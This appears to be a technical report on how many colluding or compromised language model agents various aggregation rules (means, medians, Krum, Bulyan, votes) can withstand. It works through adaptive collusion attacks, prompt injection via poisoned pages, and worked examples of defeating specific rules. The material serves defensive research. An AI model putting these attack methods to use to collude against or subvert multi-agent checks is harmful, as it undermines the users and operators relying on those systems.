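# How many colluding agents a group of language models can tolerate: breakdown points under adaptive attack

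## What is a breakdown point, and how does it apply to a group of agents?

In a multi-agent language model system, several agents work on a shared task. Each agent is a large language model, a program trained to produce text, with its own instructions and often its own tools. In many such systems, several agents answer the same question and an aggregation rule combines their outputs into one. The rule may be a vote, an average of scores, or another model that reads all the answers and writes a summary. The breakdown point is the number of agents an attacker must control to ruin the result. Statisticians have used the term since 1968 for the number of bad measurements it takes to ruin a result.

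*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies a typical case, in which a manager agent splits a user's task into subtasks and gives each one to a group of ten agents with the same role, such as analysing a legal case. The ten work separately and send their responses to the manager, which applies the aggregation rule and goes on to the next subtask. In the experiments, the attacker controlled two of the ten. If n is the number of agents and f is the number of colluders (agents whose outputs the attacker chooses jointly), then n = 10, f = 2 and the colluding fraction f/n is 0.2. The other eight agents are honest, which means only that they follow the protocol and try to answer correctly, so they can still be wrong.

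Wang and colleagues list three ways an agent can turn hostile: the system's builder may plug in agents from an untrusted third party, one of several organisations that run the agents may be malicious, or an attacker may break into the computer on which an honest agent runs. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, adds routes that need no break-in. An attacker can slip instructions into the user's request, or leave them in a web page or document that an agent will read. This last route makes f awkward to count, because if six of the ten agents read and obey the same poisoned page, one act by the attacker has produced six colluders.

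### The definition, on ten numbers

J. L. Hodges anticipated the idea in 1967, when he wrote about the "tolerance of extreme values" of various estimates. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point itself in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and then in print in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). He had worked out approximations for how a little contamination in the data moves an estimate, and he wanted some indication of how far to trust them. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Hampel, 2005), he recalled that the simplest idea that came to him was the distance to the nearest point at which the estimate goes to infinity. His rule of thumb was that the approximations are very accurate up to about a quarter of that distance and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

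Hampel's definition dealt with probability distributions, in effect with samples of unlimited size. For a group of ten agents the useful version is the one for finite samples, which David Donoho and Peter Huber published in 1983 and which Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, soon took up for fitting lines to data. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write it in a form that amounts to this. Take a list x of n numbers and a rule T that turns a list into one number. Then

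breakdown point of T at x = (1/n) × the smallest k for which sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞,

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over every list y that differs from x in at most k places. In words: replace k of the inputs with anything at all, and see whether the output can go arbitrarily far from where it was. The smallest k for which it can, divided by n, is the breakdown point.

Suppose ten agents estimate a quantity and return 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54. The mean is 50, and so is the median, the midpoint of the fifth and sixth values in order. The attacker then takes over the agent that returned 54. The other nine numbers add up to 446, so the attacker can make the mean equal any target m by sending 10m − 446. For a mean of one million, that is 9,999,554. The breakdown point of the mean is 1/10 because one bad value out of ten is enough to move it arbitrarily far.

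The median tolerates many more replacements. If the attacker replaces the four lowest values with enormous ones, the fifth and sixth values in order are 53 and 54, and the median moves to 53.5. This is an error, but it is within the range of the honest agents' values, and no choice of four replacements can push the median outside that range. With five replacements, the sixth value is the attacker's, so the attacker can move the median arbitrarily far. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's breakdown point for n numbers as ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. For ten numbers, this is 5/10.

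Some authors define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad values that a rule survives. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use this definition, which gives 0 for the mean and 4/10 for the median of ten numbers. This report always uses the smallest fraction that breaks the rule. Comparing figures across the two definitions introduces an error of one agent, which matters when there are only ten.

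No rule has a higher breakdown point than the median if it is translation equivariant, meaning that adding 7, or any other constant, to every input adds the same amount to the output. Suppose an attacker replaces five of ten numbers with copies of the honest ones, shifted up by a million. The list now has one cluster near 50 and another near 1,000,050. The same list would result if the honest numbers were near 1,000,050 and the attacker had shifted five copies down. The rule must return the same output in both cases, so in at least one of them the output is far from the honest numbers. Rules that aren't translation equivariant can exceed this limit, sometimes trivially. For example, a rule that always returns zero has a perfect breakdown point because no input can change its output.

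The breakdown point can also depend on the honest inputs. Davies and Gather apply the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, to a list of eleven numbers in which 1.3 occurs five times. Changing one other number to 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical, and the measured spread drops to zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread. The breakdown point is therefore 1/11 for this list, compared with 5/11 for eleven numbers without repeats. Language model agents often return identical answers, so they may well produce lists with many repeats.

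### Why the definition needs restating for agents

Under the formula, a statistic breaks down only if its output can go to infinity, and the outputs of agents mostly cannot. In the system described in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), worker agents propose answers, and evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. Jo combines the scores with a more robust rule than the mean, but suppose a system instead averages ten evaluators' scores on one criterion. A colluder who replaces an honest score s with a false score y moves the average by |y − s|/10, which is at most 2 points. Even ten colluders can move it by at most 20 points. The supremum in the formula is therefore never infinite, and the mean counts as perfectly robust. More generally, the MIT notes observe that any statistic that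 takes its values in a bounded, closed set trivially has a breakdown point of 1.

That verdict is useless in practice, because a shift of less than 2 points in each average can change which answer wins. Suppose all ten evaluators think answer A deserves 14 and answer B deserves 13, but one of them colludes and gives A a 0 and B a 20. The average for A falls from 14 to 12.6 and the average for B rises from 13 to 13.7, so the system returns the worse answer.

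Marc Genton and André Lucas raised a related objection in a comment published with the 2005 paper by Davies and Gather. In some statistical models, one extreme value drives the estimate to zero, which is in the middle of its permitted range and so looks unremarkable. They proposed that a rule has broken down when its output no longer carries information about the clean data. This definition seems to fit failures in written answers better. If two colluders reduce a summary to "experts disagree", it is useless to the person who asked, even though it is not extreme.

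When the output comes from a finite set, as with a multiple-choice answer or a ranking, it helps to replace the single breakdown point with a breakdown function, which Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) use in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*. For each amount of damage δ, the function gives the smallest fraction of the input that an attacker must alter to move the output by at least δ. Setting δ to infinity gives the original breakdown point. Goibert and colleagues argue that rankings require the whole function because the distances between them are bounded. They measure damage as the share of item pairs whose order changes. In one example with four items, altering less than 5% of the input distribution was enough to flip more than half the pairs in a standard consensus ranking. A small change can reverse the result when the honest rankings are spread almost evenly, but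 moving it takes a large attack when they are nearly unanimous.

### Three ways to fail

Hampel wrote that "different needs require different definitions" of the breakdown point. For groups of agents there are three worth keeping apart.

The most demanding goal for an attacker is to choose the output. For this goal, the breakdown point is the smallest colluding fraction that can produce whatever result the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues call such an attempt a targeted attack, and count it as a success when the system's final solution means the same as the one the attacker chose beforehand. The breakdown point depends on what counts as the output. In the scoring example, a single colluder can choose the winner between A and B, but the attacker would need all ten evaluators to set the average score to any chosen value, including a perfect 20.

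An attacker may only want the output to be wrong, in any way. This never takes more colluders than picking the output, since attackers who can force any output can force a wrong one, and it often takes fewer. Judging whether such an attack succeeded requires a standard of wrongness, either a known correct answer or a permitted error δ, and a baseline for the mistakes the group makes without an attacker. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, point out that agents which share a model, a prompt or a source of evidence behave alike even when they count as separate participants. Ten honest agents can then make the same mistake with no attacker present, and it would be odd to attribute that mistake to collusion.

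An attacker can also prevent the group from producing an output. Computer scientists call this a liveness failure, and settling on a bad output a safety failure. Jo describes how liveness failures happen in systems where a leader proposes an output in each round and the group votes on it. If a malicious leader's proposal fails, the group has to start again with a new leader, and several malicious leaders in a row can stall it for a long time. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), where agents exchanged messages to settle on a common number, a single hostile agent was enough to make successful agreement collapse. Larger groups agreed more slowly and less reliably even when every agent was honest, so here too the failure rate without an attacker has to be subtracted to measure the attacker's effect. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports failures to agree even when fewer than a third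 of the agents were hostile, although classical theory guarantees that a working procedure exists in that range.

A single rule can have different breakdown points in these three senses. Suppose a system returns an answer only if seven of its ten agents send the same one. Seven colluders can force any answer on their own, but four are enough to prevent the system from ever returning one, because they can stay silent.

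### What the attacker knows and controls

A statement such as "the system tolerates two colluders in ten" is incomplete without a description of what the colluders can do. Yang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they start outside the system, at the user's interface, inside as one or more of the participating agents, or in shared machinery such as the coordinator or the message router. The fraction f/n describes an attacker who controls participating agents. It is of little use for one who controls the coordinator, since whoever runs the aggregation rule can ignore all ten agents.

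Wang and colleagues vary three aspects of the attacker's knowledge: whether it has seen the honest agents' responses, whether it knows the aggregation rule, and whether it knows which language model the manager uses. An attacker could plausibly know the rule, since developers sometimes publish it to earn trust. Seeing every honest response is less likely because it would require something like a tapped communication channel, but Wang and colleagues include this case because it gives an upper bound on the threat. The attacker in TAMAS knows much less, only the agents' roles and tools and nothing about the models' internals.

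The usual assumption about attackers' actions comes from distributed computing, where an agent that may do anything is called Byzantine. Jo's list includes sending terrible answers, scoring allies high and rivals low, saying nothing, telling different agents different things, and colluding. Collusion matters because colluders work toward the same result, whereas ten separate saboteurs would partly interfere with one another.

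The damage also depends on which agents the attacker corrupts. In the example of the ten estimates, replacing the four lowest with enormous values moved the median from 50 to 53.5, but replacing the four highest would have left it at 50. The formula for the breakdown point assumes that the attacker sees all the honest inputs and makes the most damaging choice. Experiments usually test a weaker attacker. Wang and colleagues, for example, pick the affected group at random for each task. An attacker capable of adaptive corruption chooses agents while the system runs, once it is clear which ones matter.

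All of this assumes that the number of agents, n, is fixed. Yang and colleagues warn that in open systems, where agents can join or copy themselves, claims about the fraction of malicious agents mean little without rules on who counts as a participant. For example, an attacker who controls two of ten agents and registers eight more would control ten of eighteen, a majority.

### Faults, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

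Bad inputs can come from random faults, fixed attacks or adaptive attacks. In a random fault, an agent crashes or garbles a number without any aim, and several such errors may partly cancel. A fixed attack has an aim but follows a script. Jo's simulated hostile evaluators, for example, always gave full marks to hostile workers and zero to honest ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the aggregation rule to work out which message does the most harm, as the sender of 10m − 446 did. The difference matters once there is any defence, because a filter that discards scores below 5 stops an evaluator that always sends 0 but not one that has learned of the filter and sends 5. With written answers there is no formula to solve, so Wang and colleagues had a language model draft hostile responses, try them on a copy of the target system and revise them. In most of the settings they tested, this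 did more damage than the scripted attacks, with the same two colluders in ten.

The breakdown point suits adaptive attacks because an adaptive attacker searches for the worst case, and the supremum in the definition covers every possible set of false inputs, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The same standard can look too pessimistic for measurement error, which is not chosen to do the most damage.

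Experiments can therefore put an upper bound on the breakdown point, but a lower bound requires a proof. One successful attack with three colluders in ten shows that the breakdown point is at most 0.3. A hundred failed attacks with three colluders do not show that it is higher, because another attack might succeed. Proving that a rule withstands three colluders requires an argument that covers every message they could send, and such arguments also need an assumption about the honest agents. Jo assumes that honest answers are never wildly abnormal, and Wang and colleagues assume that honest responses lie close in meaning to the correct one. If the honest agents share a misconception about a question, the guarantee does not hold, however few colluders there are.

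## How many colluders can medians, trimmed means and related rules withstand?

When agents report numbers instead of text, we can prove results that hold for every message the colluders could send, because the aggregation rule is a formula and the colluders choose only some of its inputs. Most such proofs come from distributed learning, in which many machines train one model together. Each machine computes a gradient, a long list of numbers that specifies how to adjust the model, and a server combines the lists. The same theorems apply to an evaluator agent that scores an answer on five criteria, because its scores are also a list of numbers, though a much shorter one.

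### Averages and trimmed means

One colluder can set the mean of ten numbers to any value, and giving the agents different weights does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered any rule of the form λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ in which no weight is zero. A colluder in the last position who wants the output to be U sends

(U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

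and gets exactly U. If a system distrusts an agent and gives it a weight of 0.01, the attacker sends a number a hundred times larger. Low weights do help when the scale has ends. On a scale from 0 to 20, an agent with a weight of 0.01 can move the result by at most 0.2.

A trimmed mean discards the k highest and the k lowest values and averages the other n − 2k. It tolerates k colluders. A colluder's value that lies above every honest value can survive the trimming only if the k values discarded at the top, which are at least as high, also came from colluders. That takes k + 1 colluders. With k or fewer, every surviving value lies within the range of the honest ones, and so does the average. The rule fails with k + 1 colluders because, if they all send the same enormous number, one copy survives the trimming and is included in the average.

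For the ten estimates 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54, the trimmed mean with k = 2 is 50. If two colluders replace 46 and 47 with a million each, the rule discards both millions along with 48 and 49, and the average of the remaining six is about 51.7. If a third colluder replaces 48 as well, one of the three millions stays in the average and the result is about 166,700. The largest possible k for ten values is 4, which leaves only the two middle values, so the trimmed mean is the median.

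The designer has to choose k without knowing f. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a study of panels of language model judges, points out that trimming too little lets bad scores through, while trimming too much discards good scores and makes the result noisier. The version of trimming it describes discards the points farthest from the mean of all the points, and two colluders can defeat it even when it discards two. Suppose eight honest agents report 50 and the colluders report 950 and 150. The mean of all ten reports is 150, the same as one colluder's report, so the rule removes the 950 and one of the honest 50s, keeps the 150, and returns 62.5. With larger numbers, the colluders can move the result as far as they like. This attack doesn't work on a rule that trims from both ends of the sorted list.

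### Two medians for score vectors

The median of ten numbers tolerates four colluders. But evaluators often send several numbers at once, and there is more than one way to take the median of vectors.

The simplest rule is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) proved in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* that this coordinate-wise median tolerates any minority of colluders, which again means four of ten. It also handles corruption scattered across all the agents well. Suppose ten evaluators score five criteria, and a different pair sends a false score on each criterion. All ten vectors then contain a false score, but only two of the ten scores on each criterion are false, so each median stays within the range of the honest scores. A rule that selects one agent's whole vector would have to return a false score.

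The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. For single numbers it is the ordinary median. For vectors, it is the point where the pulls would balance if every input pulled on it with the same force, regardless of distance. Suppose four of ten agents collude. At a point far from the honest cluster, the six honest inputs pull back with a combined force of almost six, while the colluders' inputs can pull outwards with at most four, so the balance point cannot be far away. If five agents collude and all send the same remote point, the five honest pulls come from slightly different directions and add up to slightly less than five, so the geometric median is the colluders' point. Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown points of affine equivariant estimators of multivariate location and covariance matrices*, proved that the geometric median has the same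 breakdown point as the ordinary median, and that no translation-equivariant rule for vectors has a higher one.

### Krum and Bulyan

An average or median of vectors is usually a vector that no agent sent. This is a drawback when the vectors are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text, because the result has no matching written answer. A rule that selects one of the agents' vectors avoids this problem, since the system can return that vector's answer.

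Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues designed for gradients, selects one of the inputs. They first considered a simpler rule, which selects the input with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. It tolerates one colluder but not two. The mean minimises total squared distance, so one colluder can send an extreme value to shift the mean while the other sends the new mean. If eight honest agents send 50 and the colluders send 950 and 150, the mean is 150, and the rule selects it.

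For each vector, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors, then selects the vector with the lowest total. With n = 10 agents and f = 3 colluders, each total covers five neighbours. At most two of a colluder's neighbours can be other colluders, so at least three are honest, and the colluder can get a low total only by being close to them. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum keeps training moving in roughly the right direction if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest gradients are not too noisy. For ten agents, the proof covers up to three colluders.

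Jo gives Krum's limit as ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋, which would allow four colluders among ten agents, but this is one too many whenever n is even because the original condition is a strict inequality. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) presents a variant that counts one more neighbour and tolerates any f below n/2. Beyond the original limit, the proof no longer holds, but the rule does not necessarily break down. With n = 10 and f = 4, each total in the original rule covers four neighbours. A colluder has only three other colluders to count, so its total includes at least one honest agent, and the rule cannot select it if it is arbitrarily far away. The output stays bounded, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it points in a useful direction.

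Bulyan tolerates fewer colluders than Krum but controls each coordinate more closely. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, observed that rules based on distance leave more leeway as the number of dimensions d grows. If each coordinate of the honest vectors varies by about σ, the vectors typically lie about σ√d from their mean, and a colluder can stay within that distance while putting the whole deviation into one coordinate. To limit this, Bulyan applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors, then averages the n − 4f values nearest the median on each coordinate. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so that at least three values enter each average. Ten agents can therefore tolerate one colluder, and eleven can tolerate two. With five scores, √d is only about 2.2, and the closer control seems too small a gain to justify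 tolerating fewer colluders, but with embeddings of 1,536 numbers, √d is about 39.

For ten agents, the published conditions give the following tolerances.

| Rule | Condition | Colluders tolerated when n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or weighted average | f = 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, k dropped per side | f ≤ k | k (at most 4) |
| Median, also coordinate-wise | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Geometric median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 |
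| Krum, original version | n > 2f + 2 | 3 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 |

### Why no rule survives half

Neither these rules nor any other rule that uses only the reports can tolerate five colluders out of ten. The argument that limits translation-equivariant rules to one half extends to all such rules. If five agents report 10 and the other five report 90, either group could be the honest one. The rule returns the same output in both cases, so in at least one of them the output is at least 40 away from the honest value. If the scale is unbounded, the attacker can make this error arbitrarily large.

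Even a rule that always returns 50 is 40 away from the honest value in both cases. A randomized rule has the same odds of each output in both cases, so it cannot usually be near 10 when 10 is honest and usually near 90 when 90 is. This holds whether the aggregator is a formula or a language model, as long as it has only the reports. If it can also test the answers, for example by running code, or has reliable information that a particular agent is honest, the two cases are no longer identical.

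Acharya and colleagues make the same point about judges, noting that a corrupt majority can imitate any pattern of honest scores and so make the true score impossible to identify.

### The error grows before the rule breaks

A tolerance of four means only that four colluders cannot make the error unlimited. It can still be large enough to change a decision. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure the error with a coefficient κ. Let S be any n − f of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and let x̄ be the mean of the inputs in S. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible inputs and every choice of S,

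‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the inputs in S).

The inequality has to hold for every S because nobody knows which agents are honest. When S is the honest group, the left side is the squared distance between the output and the honest agents' average, and the right side is κ times their variance. The output is therefore at most √κ times the honest agents' standard deviation away from their average. This bound doesn't include any error the honest agents share, because that error shifts the average itself.

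For the geometric median, Allouah and colleagues proved that

κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))²

is sufficient. The term n − 2f comes from their proof: each colluder can cancel the pull of one honest agent, which leaves n − 2f honest agents to hold the output in place. With ten agents, κ is about 7 for two colluders and 36 for four. If the honest score vectors typically lie 3 points from their average, the bound on the error is 8 points with two colluders and 18 points with four.

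The table compares this bound with the bounds Allouah and colleagues proved for the trimmed mean and the adapted Krum, all with n = 10. The last row shows the smallest κ any rule could have.

| | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean, k = f | 0.8 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 36 |
| Krum, adapted | 6.8 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 18 |
| Minimum for any rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 |

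The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), which follows from a milder form of the argument about two camps. Suppose two of ten agents collude, and eight agents report 0 while two report 1. If the eight are honest, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest agents might instead be the two that reported 1 and six of those that reported 0. The reports are the same, so the rule still returns 0, but the honest average is now 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, so no rule can have κ below 1/3 in this example.

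The figures for the three named rules are upper limits on the damage, and the true worst case may be much smaller. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, showed that some bounds previously thought tight were loose. They slightly lowered the bound for Krum and gave the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, a variant practitioners often prefer, which averages several of the vectors with the lowest totals. When MultiKrum averages eight vectors out of ten, with two colluders, its true κ lies between 1.3 and 4.4.

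For single numbers, the median's worst case can be calculated exactly. Four colluders among ten agents can push the median no higher than the average of the two highest honest values. This does the most harm when the honest values are split like 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The median is then 1 and the honest average is 1/3, so the squared error is exactly twice the variance. That makes κ 2, well below the upper bound of 36, and the largest error about 1.4 standard deviations. With two colluders, κ is 1. The error therefore grows before the rule breaks, but slowly when each agent gives a single score. The bound of 36 may also be loose for vectors, where the geometric median's κ must lie between 2 and 36.

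A few colluders can also shift a median when honest inputs are evenly split, a weakness that its breakdown point doesn't measure. Suppose four honest evaluators give an answer 10 out of 20 and four give it 16, for an average of 13. Two colluders who send 16 raise the median to 16. If the group used the plain mean, they could raise it only to 14.4, by sending 20. A trimmed mean with k = 2 would return 14. The median does worst here despite its breakdown point of one half. Allouah and colleagues proved that the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum have this weakness even when colluders are a tiny fraction of the group. Their remedy replaces every input with the average of its n − f nearest inputs, itself included, before applying the rule. In the example, each 10 becomes 13 and each 16 becomes 14.5, so the median is 14.5 and its error is halved.

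Acharya and colleagues compared the geometric median with the mean for combining scores from 13 open language models, which judged responses on four or five attributes. They replaced up to half of the scores with false ones. When a corrupted judge gave each attribute either the lowest or the highest score at random, the geometric median did about 19% better than the mean. It did better by orders of magnitude when the false scores could lie far outside the scale, but a simple range check would catch those. When the judges were only imprecise, the mean did better. All the false scores followed fixed rules, so the experiment does not show what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

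The same study found that judges can fail without any attacker. When a judge's output doesn't follow the required format, the software records a score of zero on every attribute. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, but the smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual prompts in the second. Each failed judge counts toward the number of bad judges a rule can tolerate, just as a colluder does, so if one of ten judges fails, the geometric median can tolerate only three colluders among the rest.

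### What extra dimensions cost

For single numbers, the median guarantees more than a bounded error: as long as colluders are a minority, the output lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The equivalent for vectors is that the output lies in the honest agents' convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of their vectors. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, proved that this guarantee requires

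n ≥ (d + 1)f + 1,

where d is the number of coordinates. If the agents must also agree among themselves without a trusted aggregator, they need at least 3f + 1 agents as well. *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* (2016) credits the problem jointly to Vaidya and Garg and to Mendes and Herlihy.

A triangle shows why the requirement grows with d. Suppose three agents report the three corners of a triangle, and one of them may be colluding. If the agent at one corner is colluding, the output must lie on the side that joins the other two. Since any of the three could be the colluder, the output must lie on all three sides at once, which is impossible. For any d, d + 1 agents can create the same problem in d dimensions.

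If (d + 1)f + 1 agents each submit a point in d dimensions and f of them collude, the aggregator can always choose a point in the convex hull of the honest agents' points. By Tverberg's theorem, that many points can be divided into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share at least one point. The colluders can belong to at most f of the groups, so at least one group is entirely honest, and its hull contains the shared point. The aggregator does not need to know which group that is.

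With five scoring criteria, the condition is n ≥ 6f + 1, so tolerating one colluder requires at least seven agents and tolerating two requires at least thirteen. For embeddings with 1,536 coordinates, tolerating one colluder would take at least 1,538 agents. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) regard the method as only of theoretical interest for distributed learning, because it uses fewer machines than there are dimensions.

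How much the loss matters depends on what the numbers represent. In an example from Vaidya and Garg, three honest agents assign probabilities to three options: (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Even with no colluders, the coordinate-wise median is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is within the honest range, but the entries add up to 1/2, so they aren't a valid set of probabilities. Five quality scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an output slightly outside the hull is usually harmless.

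Several weaker guarantees are still possible in high dimensions. One is that each coordinate of the output lies within the range of the honest values for that coordinate, which puts the output in a box around the honest vectors. The coordinate-wise median achieves this with any minority of colluders, though a corner of the box can be far from every honest vector. Cambus and colleagues use such boxes when machines have to agree without a server, and prove that the output approximates the honest geometric median within a factor of 2√d, which is about 4.5 for five scores and 78 for 1,536 dimensions. Minimum-diameter averaging instead averages the n − f inputs that lie closest together, but the result may fall outside the convex hull of the honest vectors.

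The κ guarantee is the weakest of these in one respect, because it bounds only the distance from the honest average and so allows errors in any direction. But the κ that Allouah and colleagues proved for the geometric and coordinate-wise medians does not depend on d. The honest variance still usually grows with d, because it sums the spread over all coordinates.

Some generalisations of the median also tolerate a smaller share of colluders than the median does. One is the halfspace median, a point deep inside the data from every direction. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) gives it a breakdown point of at least 1/(d + 1) in general, where d is the number of dimensions, and up to 1/3 if the data are symmetric. With five criteria, the guaranteed figure is only 1/6. Acharya and colleagues give a higher figure,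 one half in any dimension.

### DecentLLMs

DecentLLMs, a scoring system Jo built in 2025, applies the geometric median directly to groups of language model agents. Jo designed it to replace systems in which a leader proposes one answer and the others vote on it. All the worker agents answer the user's question at the same time, without seeing one another's answers. Each evaluator agent then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five faults: contradicting facts, inventing facts, ignoring the instructions, departing from the context and faulty logic. Higher scores are better.

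Each answer thus has one five-number vector from every evaluator. The system computes the geometric median of these vectors, and the answer with the highest resulting total, out of 100, wins. No general formula gives the geometric median, so DecentLLMs uses Weiszfeld's algorithm, which improves a guess z step by step:

new z = Σ (xᵢ / ‖xᵢ − z‖) / Σ (1 / ‖xᵢ − z‖).

Each step takes a weighted average of the vectors. A vector's weight is one divided by its distance from the current guess, z, so distant vectors have little influence. The program repeats the step until z barely changes, up to 1,000 times.

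Jo assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that the agents' digital signatures are secure. A broadcast protocol prevents a colluder from sending different scores to different evaluators. Both the workers and the evaluators must have an honest majority, which Jo states as f < ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋. For ten evaluators, this strict inequality allows three colluders, one fewer than the geometric median tolerates.

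The experiments used up to nine small open models as workers and eight stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, as evaluators. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo compares this with 64 for a system that requires a two-thirds vote and 50 for one that requires a majority, but did not run either system and instead assumed that the leader would propose an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking. Choosing the top-ranked answer will beat choosing a lower one whenever the evaluators' scores are at all accurate, so the result is evidence about the scoring and not about resistance to attack.

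The time comparison also used simulated versions of the other systems, and it assumed that hostile leaders always came one after another. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of the number of hostile agents, while the other systems' times grew almost in proportion to that number.

Jo tested resistance on a single question, keeping the eight honest evaluators and adding up to seven hostile ones. Each hostile evaluator gave 100 points to the hostile worker's answer and zero to every other answer. The system still chose a correct answer from an honest worker with up to six hostile evaluators, but chose the hostile answer with seven. With three or more, some honest answers scored below the hostile one.

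The attack succeeded with seven colluders among fifteen agents, which is within the geometric median's breakdown point. The limit of ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ that Jo quotes elsewhere in the paper is also seven, although Jo describes seven of fifteen as beyond the rule's tolerance. The κ bound is weak at that limit. For n = 15 and f = 7 it is 256, which permits an error of 16 standard deviations.

Jo's published scores for this question suggest that a plain median would have resisted the attack. The honest evaluators gave the hostile answer at most 39 points out of 100 and the best honest answer at least 66. The median of fifteen totals is the eighth in order, so seven false zeros could lower the honest answer's median only to 66, and seven false scores of 100 could raise the hostile answer's median only to 39. The geometric median works with five-number vectors instead of totals. Honest evaluators who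 divide their points differently among the criteria pull it in different directions, and these pulls partly cancel, which is probably why seven colluders were enough to defeat it. We can't tell from one question which rule is better, but this one shows that two rules with the same breakdown point can give different winners.

The geometric median also protects only the scores. The highest-scoring answer wins, so a single hostile worker can make the system return a wrong answer if the honest evaluators rate that answer above all the others. Jo's hostile workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, which the honest evaluators easily spotted. Jo acknowledges that the system would be more vulnerable if honest evaluators disagreed or liked the hostile answer. They already made mistakes on this question. With only one hostile evaluator present, a wrong answer from an honest worker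 scored 83.0 and a correct one scored 55.6.

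## How many colluders can a vote among agents withstand?

Many questions have answers that can't be averaged, such as a letter on a multiple-choice test or the name of a drug. Systems usually combine such answers by plurality vote, which returns the most common one. The median of ten scores tolerates four colluders whatever the honest agents report, but the number a vote tolerates depends on how many honest agents get the question right and how many of the other honest agents make the same mistake. The arithmetic below assumes that the agents answer separately, since honest agents may change their answers after a discussion.

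### Two thresholds

Suppose a fraction α of a large group colludes. Among the honest agents, a share p gives the right answer and a share q gives the commonest wrong one, with p larger than q. Colluders who only want the result to be wrong should all vote for that wrong answer, since it already has some honest votes. As shares of the whole group, the right answer then has (1 − α)p and the wrong one has α + (1 − α)q. The vote goes wrong when

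α + (1 − α)q > (1 − α)p, which rearranges to α > (p − q) / (1 + p − q).

An attacker who wants an answer that no honest agent gives, such as the name of a particular product, gets no help from honest mistakes. The colluders have only their own votes, so they need α > (1 − α)p, or

α > p / (1 + p).

| Honest agents | Colluding fraction that makes the vote wrong | Fraction that imposes a new answer |
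|---|---|---|
| p = 1, q = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| p = 0.7, q = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The vote reaches the median's breakdown point of one half only if every honest agent answers correctly. In the last row, the honest agents favour the right answer by a clear margin, but colluders making up a sixth of the group can overturn the result. The same ten agents can therefore tolerate four colluders on one question but only one on another. If q is larger than p, the vote is wrong even without an attacker.

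A simpler guarantee does not depend on p or q. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the verdict of a majority vote stays the same as long as more than half of the models do not change theirs. Under plurality voting, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. With p = 0.7, q = 0.2 and 30% colluders, it gets 49% of all votes, and the colluders' wrong answer gets 44%.

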